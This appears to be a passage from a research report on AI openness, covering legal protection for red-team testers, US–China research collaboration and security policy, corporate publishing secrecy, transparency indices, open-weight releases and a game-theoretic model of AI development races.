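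### Legal protection for testers

Researchers who test a closed model without an invitation can lose their accounts. Testing whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent requires asking it to, which usually breaks the company's terms of use. Researchers may also worry about US laws against unauthorised access to computers and against getting around technical protections on copyrighted works. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer-access law. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and tests for bias or dangerous advice may not count as security research.

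In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find, and not to suspend their accounts. They argued that fear of losing access discourages research, and that companies which choose their own testers can favour friendly ones. Many software companies already promise not to sue people who report security holes responsibly.

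Companies have reasons to be wary of outside testers. A criminal can claim to be a researcher, and a real researcher may send identical requests. A published jailbreak may spread before the company can fix it, and testers may come across other people's private data. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers, and giving anyone who loses an account a way to appeal. Testers can also report a problem privately and agree to wait a fixed time before publishing, as is common with software flaws.

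These answers deal with most of the objections to the promise not to sue, which would be a small burden for an honest company. The promise about accounts is harder to keep, because a company that suspects an attack has to act before anyone can investigate. Vetting would help, but it would exclude some unaffiliated people who are good at finding jailbreaks. Neither promise would give outsiders access to the conversation logs. Strauss and colleagues want researchers to have structured access to such records, but they acknowledge that disclosure could expose companies to lawsuits and would probably require some protection from liability.

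## Research collaboration between countries

Researchers can read a foreign laboratory's papers and download its models without speaking to anyone there. If they work with the laboratory, they also learn things it hasn't published, such as which ideas failed, and can get help from its staff. A hospital that can't legally send its patients' scans abroad can run a foreign partner's program on them and report the results.

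*The mover's advantage*, a study of scientists who emigrate, describes knowledge as "largely tacit and embedded in individuals". People who change countries take this knowledge with them, and many keep working with the colleagues they left. *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2023) traced AI scientists who had published in one of the two countries before moving to the other. Those who moved to China were nearly 20 times as likely to write papers with colleagues in the United States as similar scientists in China who had not moved (54 per cent against 3). For scientists who moved to the United States, the equivalent figures for writing with colleagues in China were 42 and 1.5 per cent. Ten years after a move to China, the rate had dropped from 57 per cent to about 36, but among those who moved to the United States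 it had risen slightly.

Counts of joint papers measure only part of the research exchange between countries. They leave out students who return home and start companies, advice credited only in a paper's acknowledgements, and most of the work inside companies that don't publish. They can also overstate collaboration, because a paper by a single scientist with posts in both Beijing and Boston may be counted as international.

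### Joint papers and what chance would predict

International collaboration has become common in AI research. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) covers about 497,000 papers from the field's main conferences and journals, and by 2020 nearly half had authors in more than one country. This is partly because teams have grown, from an average of 2.1 authors per paper in 1990 to 4.2 in 2021, and larger teams are more likely to include authors in different countries.

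Raw counts also favour big countries. In 2021 France wrote 198 AI papers with Italy and only 52 with Tunisia, but those 52 were 15 per cent of Tunisia's international papers, while the 198 were 5 per cent of Italy's. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, allowed for size by working out how many papers two countries would write together if they chose partners at random. They took 1,992,760 AI papers from 1990 to 2021. For each year, a computer generated 500 imaginary networks in which every country kept, on average, its real number of partner countries and of joint papers, but the pairings were otherwise random. They then calculated a score for each real pair:

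*z* = (observed joint papers − expected joint papers) / standard deviation

The expected number is the average over the 500 networks, and the standard deviation measures how much the number varies between them. Suppose two countries wrote 350 papers together, and the random networks gave an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 100. Then *z* = (350 − 100)/100 = 2.5. Gallo and colleagues called a tie significant if *z* averaged more than 2 over the years 2017 to 2021, so this one would qualify. The large standard deviation in this example is realistic. For pairs that publish a lot together, the standard deviation in their model is about equal to the expected number, so a significant tie needs roughly three times as many papers as chance would produce.

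The United States had significant ties with 46 countries on several continents. China had significant ties with 17, mostly neighbours or long-standing partners such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The two had no significant tie with each other, although their researchers have written more AI papers together since 2008 than those of any other pair of countries.

Joint papers can increase while a relationship weakens in this sense, as another invented example shows.

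| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Joint papers | 900 | 3,000 |
| Expected number | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Standard deviation | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| *z* | −0.1 | −0.4 |

The two countries wrote more than three times as many papers together, but their total fell from 90 to 60 per cent of the expected number. The United States and China have followed this pattern since 2000, both in joint papers and in citations of each other's work. The scores look small because a pair of countries can't write fewer than zero papers, so *z* can hardly go below −1 in this model. When Gallo and colleagues corrected for the wide variation between random networks, the gap became more significant.

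Politics can't fully explain the divergence. The two countries began to diverge long before their governments came into conflict over technology, and most other large producers of AI research have also been diverging from one another. Britain, Germany, France and Italy have significant ties with smaller European countries but not with each other. The random networks also don't account for distance and language, which affect whom people choose to work with.

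Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China, while India, South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan and Poland moved closer to China and away from the United States. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both. A Chinese idea might still reach the United States through a group in Paris or Toronto even if no American has worked on it directly, though Gallo and colleagues did not trace individual ideas.

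Their data on joint papers stop in 2021, before the United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China. Later figures are less complete. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which US–China AI papers quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1 per cent in the last year of that period. It also found that the share of internationally co-authored papers at leading machine-learning conferences fell between 2020 and 2024, and linked this to fewer US–China papers. China was still the top partner of American AI researchers in 2024, according to Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025). WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* found that 141 of 5,290 papers at NeurIPS, the field's best-known conference, had authors in both countries.

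### The China Initiative

Researchers have used the period after 2018 to study what scientists lose when they stop collaborating. In August 2018 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, called on universities to look into undisclosed foreign money and influence. That November the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, which brought 77 cases before it ended in early 2022. Only a small share included economic espionage charges, and many accused researchers of hiding Chinese jobs or income while receiving federal grants. By July 2021 the NIH's separate investigations had involved at least 214 scientists, about 90 per cent of them over links to China.

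Most scientists with collaborators in China never faced an investigation, but they had reason to hesitate before starting another joint project. Economists compared these scientists with those whose foreign collaborators were in other countries. They used difference-in-differences, which measures how each group changed after 2018 and subtracts one change from the other. This cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general slowdown during the pandemic.

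*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) covers American life scientists. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) covers researchers in China, and *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers American scientists and engineers in general.

| Study | Scientists affected | Comparison group | Change relative to comparison group |
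|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 in the US with co-authors in China | 78,086 in the US with other foreign co-authors | Papers down 2 per cent, citations down about 10 |
| Aghion and colleagues | Researchers in China with US co-authors | Researchers in China with European co-authors | Citations down 6 per cent, papers in top journals down about 9 |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | 6,926 in the US with at least three papers with Chinese co-authors | 13,685 in the US with other foreign co-authors | Federal funding down 17.5 per cent, larger changes of topic |

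The American life scientists published almost as many papers as before, but other researchers cited those papers less. They did not make up the loss by working more with scientists in other countries. Jia and colleagues couldn't tell whether the papers were worse or people had become reluctant to cite them. They also interviewed 12 scientists, several of whom had depended on students, laboratories or machines in China. Some had changed their research topics, and two thought they had done their best work with their Chinese colleagues. Changes in Chinese pandemic policy could have affected the results, although the decline began in 2019, before the pandemic.

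Li, Ma and colleagues found that scientists who switched topics lost no more federal funding than the comparison group, while those who kept their old topics did. Switching didn't help scientists in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology, those of Asian descent or those early in their careers. By the end of 2021, 92 per cent of the affected group were still publishing, compared with 95 per cent of the comparison group. Funding may have fallen partly because some scientists stopped applying. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) surveyed scientists of Chinese origin in the United States and found that a majority felt the threat of investigation. Some were considering avoiding federal grants, especially in engineering and computer science.

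In China, the strongest researchers lost the most, particularly in fields that Americans dominated. Aghion and colleagues found that losing an American coauthor reduced output in top journals by about four times the American's share of the authorship. For a paper with four authors, one of them American, that is a loss of a whole paper rather than a quarter of one, as if the others could not have written it without the American. They estimate that without these losses China would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 60,000. This estimate is rough because it applies the effect on one group of researchers to the whole country. China's output kept rising quickly despite the losses.

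In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) found little or no fall in output among researchers in China who had used American research. This doesn't contradict the result from Aghion and colleagues, who studied researchers who had written papers with Americans. Researchers who lost a co-author could not replace that person by downloading papers, while those who only read American work could go on reading it. The difference between the results is some of the best evidence that collaboration provides something publication doesn't. It also helps explain why these losses are smaller than those of the First World War, when scientists lost access to foreign papers as well.

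Flynn and colleagues found larger effects on people. Ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 8 to 11 per cent less productive, and ethnically Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely to enter American doctoral programmes. Many chose other English-speaking countries instead. These changes began around 2016, before the China Initiative, and extended to people with no professional ties to China. Hostility and fear therefore probably caused some of the damage that the other studies attribute to the policies of 2018.

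None of the four studies isolates AI. Biologists may depend more than AI researchers on a partner's equipment, so the 10 per cent fall in citations could overstate the effect in AI. The effect on students is probably more relevant. AlShebli and colleagues found that China was the largest source of AI scientists who moved to the United States. A student who goes to Toronto instead of Boston won't affect the count of joint papers for several years.

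### Did the policies cause the overall decline?

Collaboration between the United States and China in all fields fell from 2019, according to *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022). The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, found that collaboration in technical research also peaked in 2019, and its *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* treats the fall as a sign that security policies were having an effect.

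Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, doubts that China's figures show security rules reducing international collaboration. China published about 604,000 papers in 2018 and 1.31 million in 2025. Papers with only Chinese addresses rose from 464,000 to 1.08 million, so international papers rose from about 140,000 to 230,000, even though their share of the total fell from 23 to 18 per cent. The share fell least in computer science, engineering and other fields with military uses, by 3 to 6 percentage points, and most in fields such as psychology and nursing. If security rules had caused the decline, the share should have fallen most in the fields with military uses.

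This is a good argument against blaming the whole decline on policy, but Wagner's figures combine all of China's foreign partners. Chinese computer scientists could have replaced Americans with Europeans without changing the total. Aghion and colleagues found something like this. The American share of co-authors on Chinese papers dropped sharply from 2018, while the European share kept growing. China's research can expand and remain international while the researchers who had worked most closely with Americans do worse than they otherwise would have.

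### Are international papers better?

Papers with authors in several countries usually get more citations. Wagner reports that Chinese papers with foreign co-authors received between 1.7 and 1.9 times the world average number of citations for their field and year from 2018 to 2022, while purely Chinese papers received 0.85 times the average in 2018. AlShebli and colleagues compared matched AI papers and found that researchers in the United States and China had more impact when they worked together than when either group worked without the other.

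But strong researchers may collaborate more. Before the NIH investigations, the American life scientists with Chinese co-authors were already publishing twice as many papers a year as the comparison group and receiving more than three times as many citations. International projects may also have more money and larger teams. And because scientists tend to cite people they know, colleagues in both countries might cite a paper with authors in each, even if it is no better than other papers.

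*Is collaboration among scientists related to the citation impact of papers* (Bornmann, 2016) used experts' ratings of biomedical papers to separate quality from popularity. Papers from larger and more international groups received more citations even when experts rated them no higher, so most of the citation advantage seemed to have little to do with quality.

In *Are internationally co-authored journal articles better quality?*, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) analysed the confidential grades, from one to four stars, that British assessors had given 148,977 articles for originality, significance and rigour. After allowing for the number of authors, having foreign co-authors improved the odds of a higher grade in 27 of 34 subject areas. The advantage came from co-authors in other rich countries, while papers with co-authors in poorer countries tended to get lower grades. An analysis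 of the previous round of grades, which allowed for many more factors, had found an advantage in only four of 36 fields, but computer science was one of the four.

Thelwall and colleagues did not control for how good the individual researchers were, so selection could still explain part of their result. The studies of the China Initiative handle this problem better because they follow the same people before and after their collaborations became risky. Their results suggest that collaboration has a real but moderate benefit. This estimate may still be too high, because the affected scientists also lost funding and worked under suspicion, either of which could have harmed their research even if they had kept their collaborators.

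### The case for research-security rules

Governments and universities have had serious reasons to introduce rules that require scientists to disclose foreign jobs and funding, or that restrict money for some partnerships. The Justice Department said that about 60 per cent of all trade-secret theft cases had some connection to China. A scientist with an undisclosed second employer may have promised the same work to both employers. *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (2022), an earlier version of the study by Jia, Roberts and colleagues, cites research by Jeffrey Stoff and Glenn Tiffert that found American institutions writing papers with Chinese institutions affiliated with the military.

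If joint research gives partners skills and informal knowledge that papers don't contain, it helps military laboratories as well as hospitals. Defenders of open collaboration often reply that university scientists publish their results anyway, but that doesn't address what the papers leave out.

A better reply is that broad pressure stops much harmless work for each dangerous project it prevents. Suppose 10 of 1,000 joint projects would help a foreign military, and fear of investigation ends a fifth of all projects at random. That prevents 2 dangerous projects and 198 harmless ones, while 8 dangerous ones continue. A check that caught 8 of the 10 and wrongly blocked 20 others would stop far more dangerous projects and far fewer harmless ones. The real numbers are unknown, but Flynn and colleagues' evidence that people without ties to China also suffered suggests that the pressure was poorly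 targeted. Thorp (2022), editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, argued in the editorial *The China Initiative must end* that the cases had produced very little evidence of trade secrets reaching China. That doesn't show how much theft the campaign deterred. The fall in joint papers that ASPI welcomes doesn't show this either, because scientists may have given up mostly harmless projects.

*U.S.-China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, a brief from the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours diplomatic restraint, recommends protecting specific technologies and keeping other channels of collaboration open. One reason it gives is that American scientists who work with Chinese colleagues can see what China is able to do. Another Quincy Institute brief points out that China's political controls and data laws deter foreign researchers, but that indiscriminate American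 barriers would still drive some of them to China.

Disclosure rules and checks on particular partners are easier to justify than suspicion of everyone with Chinese colleagues. They are hard to apply to AI, however, because a method for finding tumours in scans may also find vehicles in satellite pictures. Officials who rely on how scientists describe their work could easily miss the second use. In a sample of computer science papers, Wagner found that authors in China used fewer security-related words after 2018, while authors worldwide used more. The authors in China may have changed their research or only the wording of their abstracts.

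## Why competition makes companies publish less

Governments can discourage scientists from working with foreign colleagues, but a company can tell its staff not to publish. This matters in AI because companies employ most of the researchers. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) found that 68 per cent of AI researchers in the United States worked in industry in 2019, up from 48 per cent in 2001.

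### What a company gains and loses

Publishing discoveries helps a company recruit. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* describes how large technology companies attracted academics for a decade with better pay and a promise that they could keep publishing.

Papers also show employers whom to hire. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compares people who got a paper into ICLR, a leading AI conference, the first time they submitted with similar first-time submitters whose rejected papers had almost the same ratings from referees. Acceptance made an author about 3 percentage points more likely to move to one of six large technology companies within a year, and 4.5 to 6.7 points more likely over the next two years. The effect was largest for students and recent graduates. Companies pay up to $100,000 to sponsor the conference,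 and many of them hold recruiting events there. Authors from smaller companies also became more likely to leave for the six large ones, so a company that lets its staff publish makes them easier to poach.

Publishing can also impress customers and investors, and outsiders may improve what a company releases. Some companies gain most from selling complements, the things people buy to use with what the company gives away. Nvidia, for example, sells chips, so it profits when free software and models lead people to run more AI.

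When a company publishes a discovery, its rivals can use it too. Drug companies can publish a finding and still protect it with a patent, but AI companies often gain little by disclosing an advance, Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas told the newspaper China Science Daily (许, 2026, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*). Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta gave the newspaper the example of the transformer. Google patented parts of it, but nobody pays Google to use it.

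Suppose publishing a method is worth $20 million to a company in easier hiring and free improvements, but lets rivals take 1 per cent of its sales. A company with sales of $100 million would lose $1 million and should publish, while one with sales of $10 billion would lose $100 million for the same gain and should keep the method secret. These numbers are invented, but the leading laboratories changed their policies in roughly this way as they began to earn money from their models.

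### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges and no products. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world. OpenAI was more careful on a mission page from its early years. It promised not to keep information private "for private benefit", but expected to create formal procedures for withholding technology that raised safety concerns.

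OpenAI first withheld a major model in February 2019, when it released only a much smaller version of GPT-2, a model that could write paragraphs of believable text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave the danger of malicious use as the reason. OpenAI then published larger versions in stages, so that it and several partner institutions could look for misuse before each step, and released the full model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The digital-rights group EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld GPT-2, but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

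Between the first and last stages, OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. In 2020 OpenAI sold access to its next model, GPT-3, but did not release the weights, though the GPT-3 paper gave the model's size and the sources of its training text. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it became a huge commercial success. Four months later, *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape" and safety as reasons.

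Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that both reasons for publishing less, competition and safety, were "self evident", according to downes.ca. He said that competition was the more important reason for the time being, and that safety would become more important as models became more powerful. Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach, he answered, "Flat out, we were wrong." The blog post that quotes this reply, timboucher.ca's *Incoming hot take on this Verge article about someone from OpenAI*, argues that if AGI will be too powerful to give away, it may also be too powerful for a profit-making company to control.

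Google's laboratories had been among the most open in the industry, but Semafor reported that after ChatGPT's release the top AI companies began asking employees to keep their achievements secret, and in some cases to stop publishing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had new rules for publishing. Generative AI papers that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers had to persuade more colleagues that a paper should be published. One former researcher said the company had held back results that made Google's Gemini models look worse than rivals' models. DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year. That may well be true, since a company can publish many papers on biology or weather forecasting while keeping its best ideas about language models secret.

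Companies also still publish what their models produce. OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers from October 2026 advertised its AI, and rivals could learn little from them about how OpenAI had trained it.

### Separating safety from commerce

Asking who could use each withheld detail helps separate fear of misuse from competition as a motive. A criminal with a model's weights could remove its safeguards, so the danger of misuse is a real reason to keep the weights private. The number of chips used to train GPT-4 would hardly help that criminal, who could not afford them, but a competing laboratory could use it to judge what scale of training was worth trying. Fear of misuse explains the decision on GPT-2 fairly well, but not most of what OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report.

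OpenAI could reply that helping rivals is dangerous because it brings powerful AI closer before anyone knows how to control it. This is a serious argument, but a company protecting its profits would be just as secretive, so outsiders can't tell from the secrecy which motive a company has. They can learn more from what it does when the two motives conflict. A company worried mainly about safety would still show the details to independent auditors in confidence, and would publish unflattering test results and methods for making models safer.

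OpenAI runs a blog for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI's *Hello World* says the blog will carry work that would otherwise have gone unpublished, partly to get outside criticism. But publishing this kind of research puts a company at relatively little competitive disadvantage. The reported suppression of unflattering comparisons at DeepMind would be harder to defend on safety grounds, because customers and regulators need to know if a model is less safe than its competitors.

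### Counting the missing papers

Outsiders cannot count the results a company has withheld, so economists have studied how people's publications change when they join one. Akcigit and colleagues linked publication records to US employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. They compared people who left universities for industry between 2004 and 2018 with people of the same age and field who switched universities. Because both groups had chosen to change jobs, this comparison avoids some of the differences between people who move and people who stay.

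Three years later, those who had gone into industry published 65 per cent fewer papers a year than they would have if their output had changed as the other group's did. They also obtained 530 per cent more patents, but they had started with few, and their chance of obtaining any patent in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points. Their pay rose 63 per cent more than that of people who moved between universities.

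The two groups' output had been changing at similar rates before the move, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But some of the people who chose industry may have already lost interest in writing papers and would have published less wherever they worked. "Industry" here means any employer outside higher education, including health care, where many of the older researchers went. Most importantly, the study can't distinguish research that companies kept secret from research that never happened because scientists were busy building products.

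Miserocchi and colleagues compared people who joined Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM with people who took tenure-track university jobs. After five years, the company group's output of AI papers had fallen by about 46 per cent relative to the university group's, and its output of other computer science papers by about 65 per cent. From this they calculated that the public loses roughly 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other computer science papers a year.

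These totals are rough because researchers who joined the six companies had been publishing more and more before they moved. If they had rushed out papers to attract an offer, the later drop exaggerates the loss. If their output would have kept rising at a university, the drop understates the loss. A loss of 1,050 papers is also small compared with the 5,290 that appeared at a single NeurIPS conference. The missing papers were probably not the best ones, because people who joined the six companies became more likely to write highly cited AI papers.

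Both studies mainly cover a more open period. Miserocchi and colleagues followed people for five years after a move, and their records end in 2023, so they could use only moves up to 2018. The comparison by Akcigit and colleagues also stops in 2018. Google and Meta were still encouraging publication then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the six companies. The drop could be larger for someone joining a leading laboratory today.

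In July 2026, John Ioannidis of Stanford and colleagues posted a preprint on all 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion at some time between 1998 and 2025. Ioannidis had been one of the first to question the lack of peer-reviewed research behind Theranos, the blood-testing company later exposed as a fraud, and wanted to know whether AI companies were similar. According to 许, the group counted papers whose first or corresponding author was a company employee, which usually means the company did much of the work.

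More than half the companies had no such paper. The rest had 2,077 between them. In 2025 these start-ups produced only about one in a thousand AI papers. OpenAI received nearly 40 per cent of the citations, but even there only eight of about 4,500 employees had written five or more papers that met the test.

These figures show how little the start-ups contribute to the scientific literature, but they are a poor measure of secrecy. Many of the companies apply existing AI to a particular business and may have no research to publish. The group also left out blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now announce most of their work. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told China Science Daily that where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or weights for others to check its results and build on them.

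### The Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tried to measure disclosure more directly. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scores companies on what they reveal about their most important models. A company gets a point for each of 100 items it discloses, such as how much computing power it used, whether outsiders assessed the model's risks, and its rules for users.

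| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | How the method changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | First edition, using public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted their own reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | New indicators, some of them stricter |

The changes in method make the averages hard to compare. Much of the rise in 2024 came from asking the companies for reports, which revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers set stricter criteria for several indicators in 2025. They also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, all of which scored in the bottom half.

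Changes at individual companies are more informative. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that Amazon lost 2 points between 2024 and 2025, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Stricter indicators might explain the smaller losses, but probably not the largest. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes, for instance, that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Even AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used for training.

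The index only partly supports the idea that competition causes secrecy. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three highest scorers, sell mainly to other businesses, and none of them makes frontier models, so they have fewer secrets to protect. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. In 2023, however, the ten companies between them satisfied 82 of the 100 indicators, though none satisfied more than 54 on its own, so a company could make most of these disclosures individually and stay in business.

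A company can also share valuable research and still score badly. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba have given away some of the world's most widely used model weights, but they averaged only 30 points in 2025.

### Why some companies still give away weights

Training a large model costs millions of dollars, and once its weights are public, any cloud company can run it and charge for the service. The developer therefore needs another way to benefit. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2024 that Meta's business did not depend on selling access to models, so it lost little by releasing Llama. Meta also wanted to avoid depending on a rival's closed model the way its apps depend on Apple's phones. Amazon and Alibaba can benefit from free models because they rent out computers, which people who download the models often need.

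Companies that are behind have less to lose from openness. Few customers will pay for a closed model that is slightly worse than the best, but many will try a free one, and some will improve it or write software that works with it. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that secrecy would protect an AI company only temporarily, and that openness helped attract talented people. Chinese developers have another reason to release their models, since foreign customers who would hesitate to send their data to China can run a downloaded model on their own machines.

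These reasons become weaker as a model improves. Alibaba released the weights of many Qwen models, but in November 2026 Bloomberg reported that it had launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights. Alibaba claimed that the model could rival the best ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. It had also kept earlier Max models closed. The most likely explanation is that Alibaba uses the free models to win users and developers, and hopes to charge them for the best one. If it released Qwen4-Max's weights, other cloud companies could sell the same model for little more than it costs to run.

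Companies don't decide whether to release a model on quality alone. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, in the same month. Moonshot is a much smaller company and gets more from the attention. It could still become less open, as Meta began to do in July 2025, when Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released as AI approached superintelligence. He gave safety as the reason, but Meta was also starting to spend far more on its models.

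### A race with a chance of disaster

So far, a company that helps its rivals can at worst lose sales. If AGI gave its first builder enormous power, and a careless builder could cause a catastrophe, competition could also make companies take less care. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, analysed this possibility in *Racing to the Precipice*, first circulated in 2013.

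In their model, each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds AGI first. The winner then avoids disaster with probability *s*. For example, a team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3 and loses to a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.4. The chance of disaster is then 80 per cent.

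A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that two teams, with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, know neither their own capability nor each other's. Both choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If one team lowered its level to 0.49, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to about 51 per cent, but its chance of winning safely would stay at about 25 per cent (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and 0.49 × 0.51 = 0.2499). It therefore has no reason to lower its safety level further.

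Now suppose the teams know that their capabilities are 0.7 and 0.6. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.5 again, it would score 0.2. The weaker team could then choose 0.39, score 0.21 and win for certain. To prevent this, the stronger team has to reduce its safety to 0.1, which gives it a score of 0.6 that the weaker team could match only by taking no precautions. The chance of disaster is now 90 per cent. Knowing the capabilities makes this race more dangerous because each team can see that a small cut in safety will decide who wins.

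If there are two teams and neither knows its own or the other's capability, each chooses a safety level of *s* = μ/(2*e*). A team that knows only its own capability, *c*, chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*). If both capabilities are public, the stronger team can choose a safety level up to the gap between them divided by *e*. In each case the level can't go above 1. The chance of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, is as follows:

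| Maximum capability, μ | Enmity, *e* | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that more information increases the danger. The table supports this if the alternative is that teams know nothing, but that is hardly realistic, because a laboratory knows a good deal about its own abilities. If each team already knows its own capability, learning the other's raises the risk in the second row but lowers it in the third, where a team well ahead of a less hated rival can see that it is safe to be careful.

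The model's other results depend less on what the teams know. Enmity makes the race more dangerous, and so does a larger number of teams. In the first row, a third team would raise the risk under complete ignorance from 50 to 67 per cent.

### What the race model implies for openness

Publishing a training method can matter more than publishing a benchmark score, because it makes rivals more capable instead of only showing them how capable a laboratory is. Suppose two teams with publicly known capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 are racing with *e* = 1. The leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4. If it publishes its methods and the other team's capability rises to 0.8, the leader can maintain a level of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 90 per cent.

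Bostrom made this argument without the mathematics in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected open research to speed up progress a little and spread its benefits in the near term, which he thought was mostly good. Close to AGI, though, a laboratory with a long lead could pause to work on safety, but if its rivals had all its methods, they would overtake it. But openness also makes a single company or government less likely to end up with all the power. Bostrom therefore considered openness about safety techniques and a laboratory's goals more clearly beneficial than openness about code and methods.

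Several of the race model's assumptions are doubtful. It treats safety only as a disadvantage, but customers also want models that follow instructions and don't leak their data, so some safety work helps a company to compete. It also assumes that one company wins, at a single moment. But the leading companies release models every few months, and even the best open-weight models are only some months behind. A laboratory may never have the long lead that Bostrom imagined it using to pause, and if it did, it might use the time to make its model more powerful.

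The teams also can't make agreements or check each other's precautions. If two teams could both be held to a safety level of 1, the stronger one would have good reason to accept, because it would still win and nobody would face a disaster. A weaker team with an enmity of 1 would gain nothing unless it got a share of the benefits, which would in effect reduce its enmity. Letting outsiders inspect a laboratory's precautions could therefore make the race safer, even if publishing its methods would make it more dangerous. Nobody can measure μ or *e* for real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts.

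### The case against speed

The usual argument for open research is that it speeds up science, but some people would count that against it. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told China Science Daily that AI research could hasten the arrival of models with serious social and safety problems whether or not companies published it. In March 2023, thousands of people, including Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

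People who favor going slower argue that methods of controlling AI, and laws to govern it, take time to develop, and that a mistake with AGI might be impossible to reverse. In their view, a better chance of avoiding disaster would justify a delay of a few years. The main objection is that delay also harms people, such as those with diseases that better AI might help cure. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how likely a disaster is and whether anyone would use the extra time well, and disagreements about openness often begin as disagreements about these questions.

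Commercial secrecy is a clumsy way to slow AI down. It slows newcomers more than the companies nearest to AGI, and it can hide test results that might persuade a government to intervene. Someone who wants to slow AI down would do better to favor publishing safety research and withholding research that makes models more capable.

Researchers can't always tell safety research apart from research that makes AI more commercially useful. In 2017, a group from OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems using people's judgements of which of two outputs was better. They developed it partly to make AI safer, and it makes language models more likely to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. It also helped turn GPT-3, which often ignored what users wanted, into ChatGPT, the product that started the commercial race.

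## Misuse, theft and government limits on sharing

Criminals and hostile states can read the papers and download the weights that an AI company publishes, just as its rivals can. A paper about a training method helps only readers with the staff and computing power to apply it, but weights are a finished model that anyone who can rent enough chips can use the same day.

### Losing control of the weights

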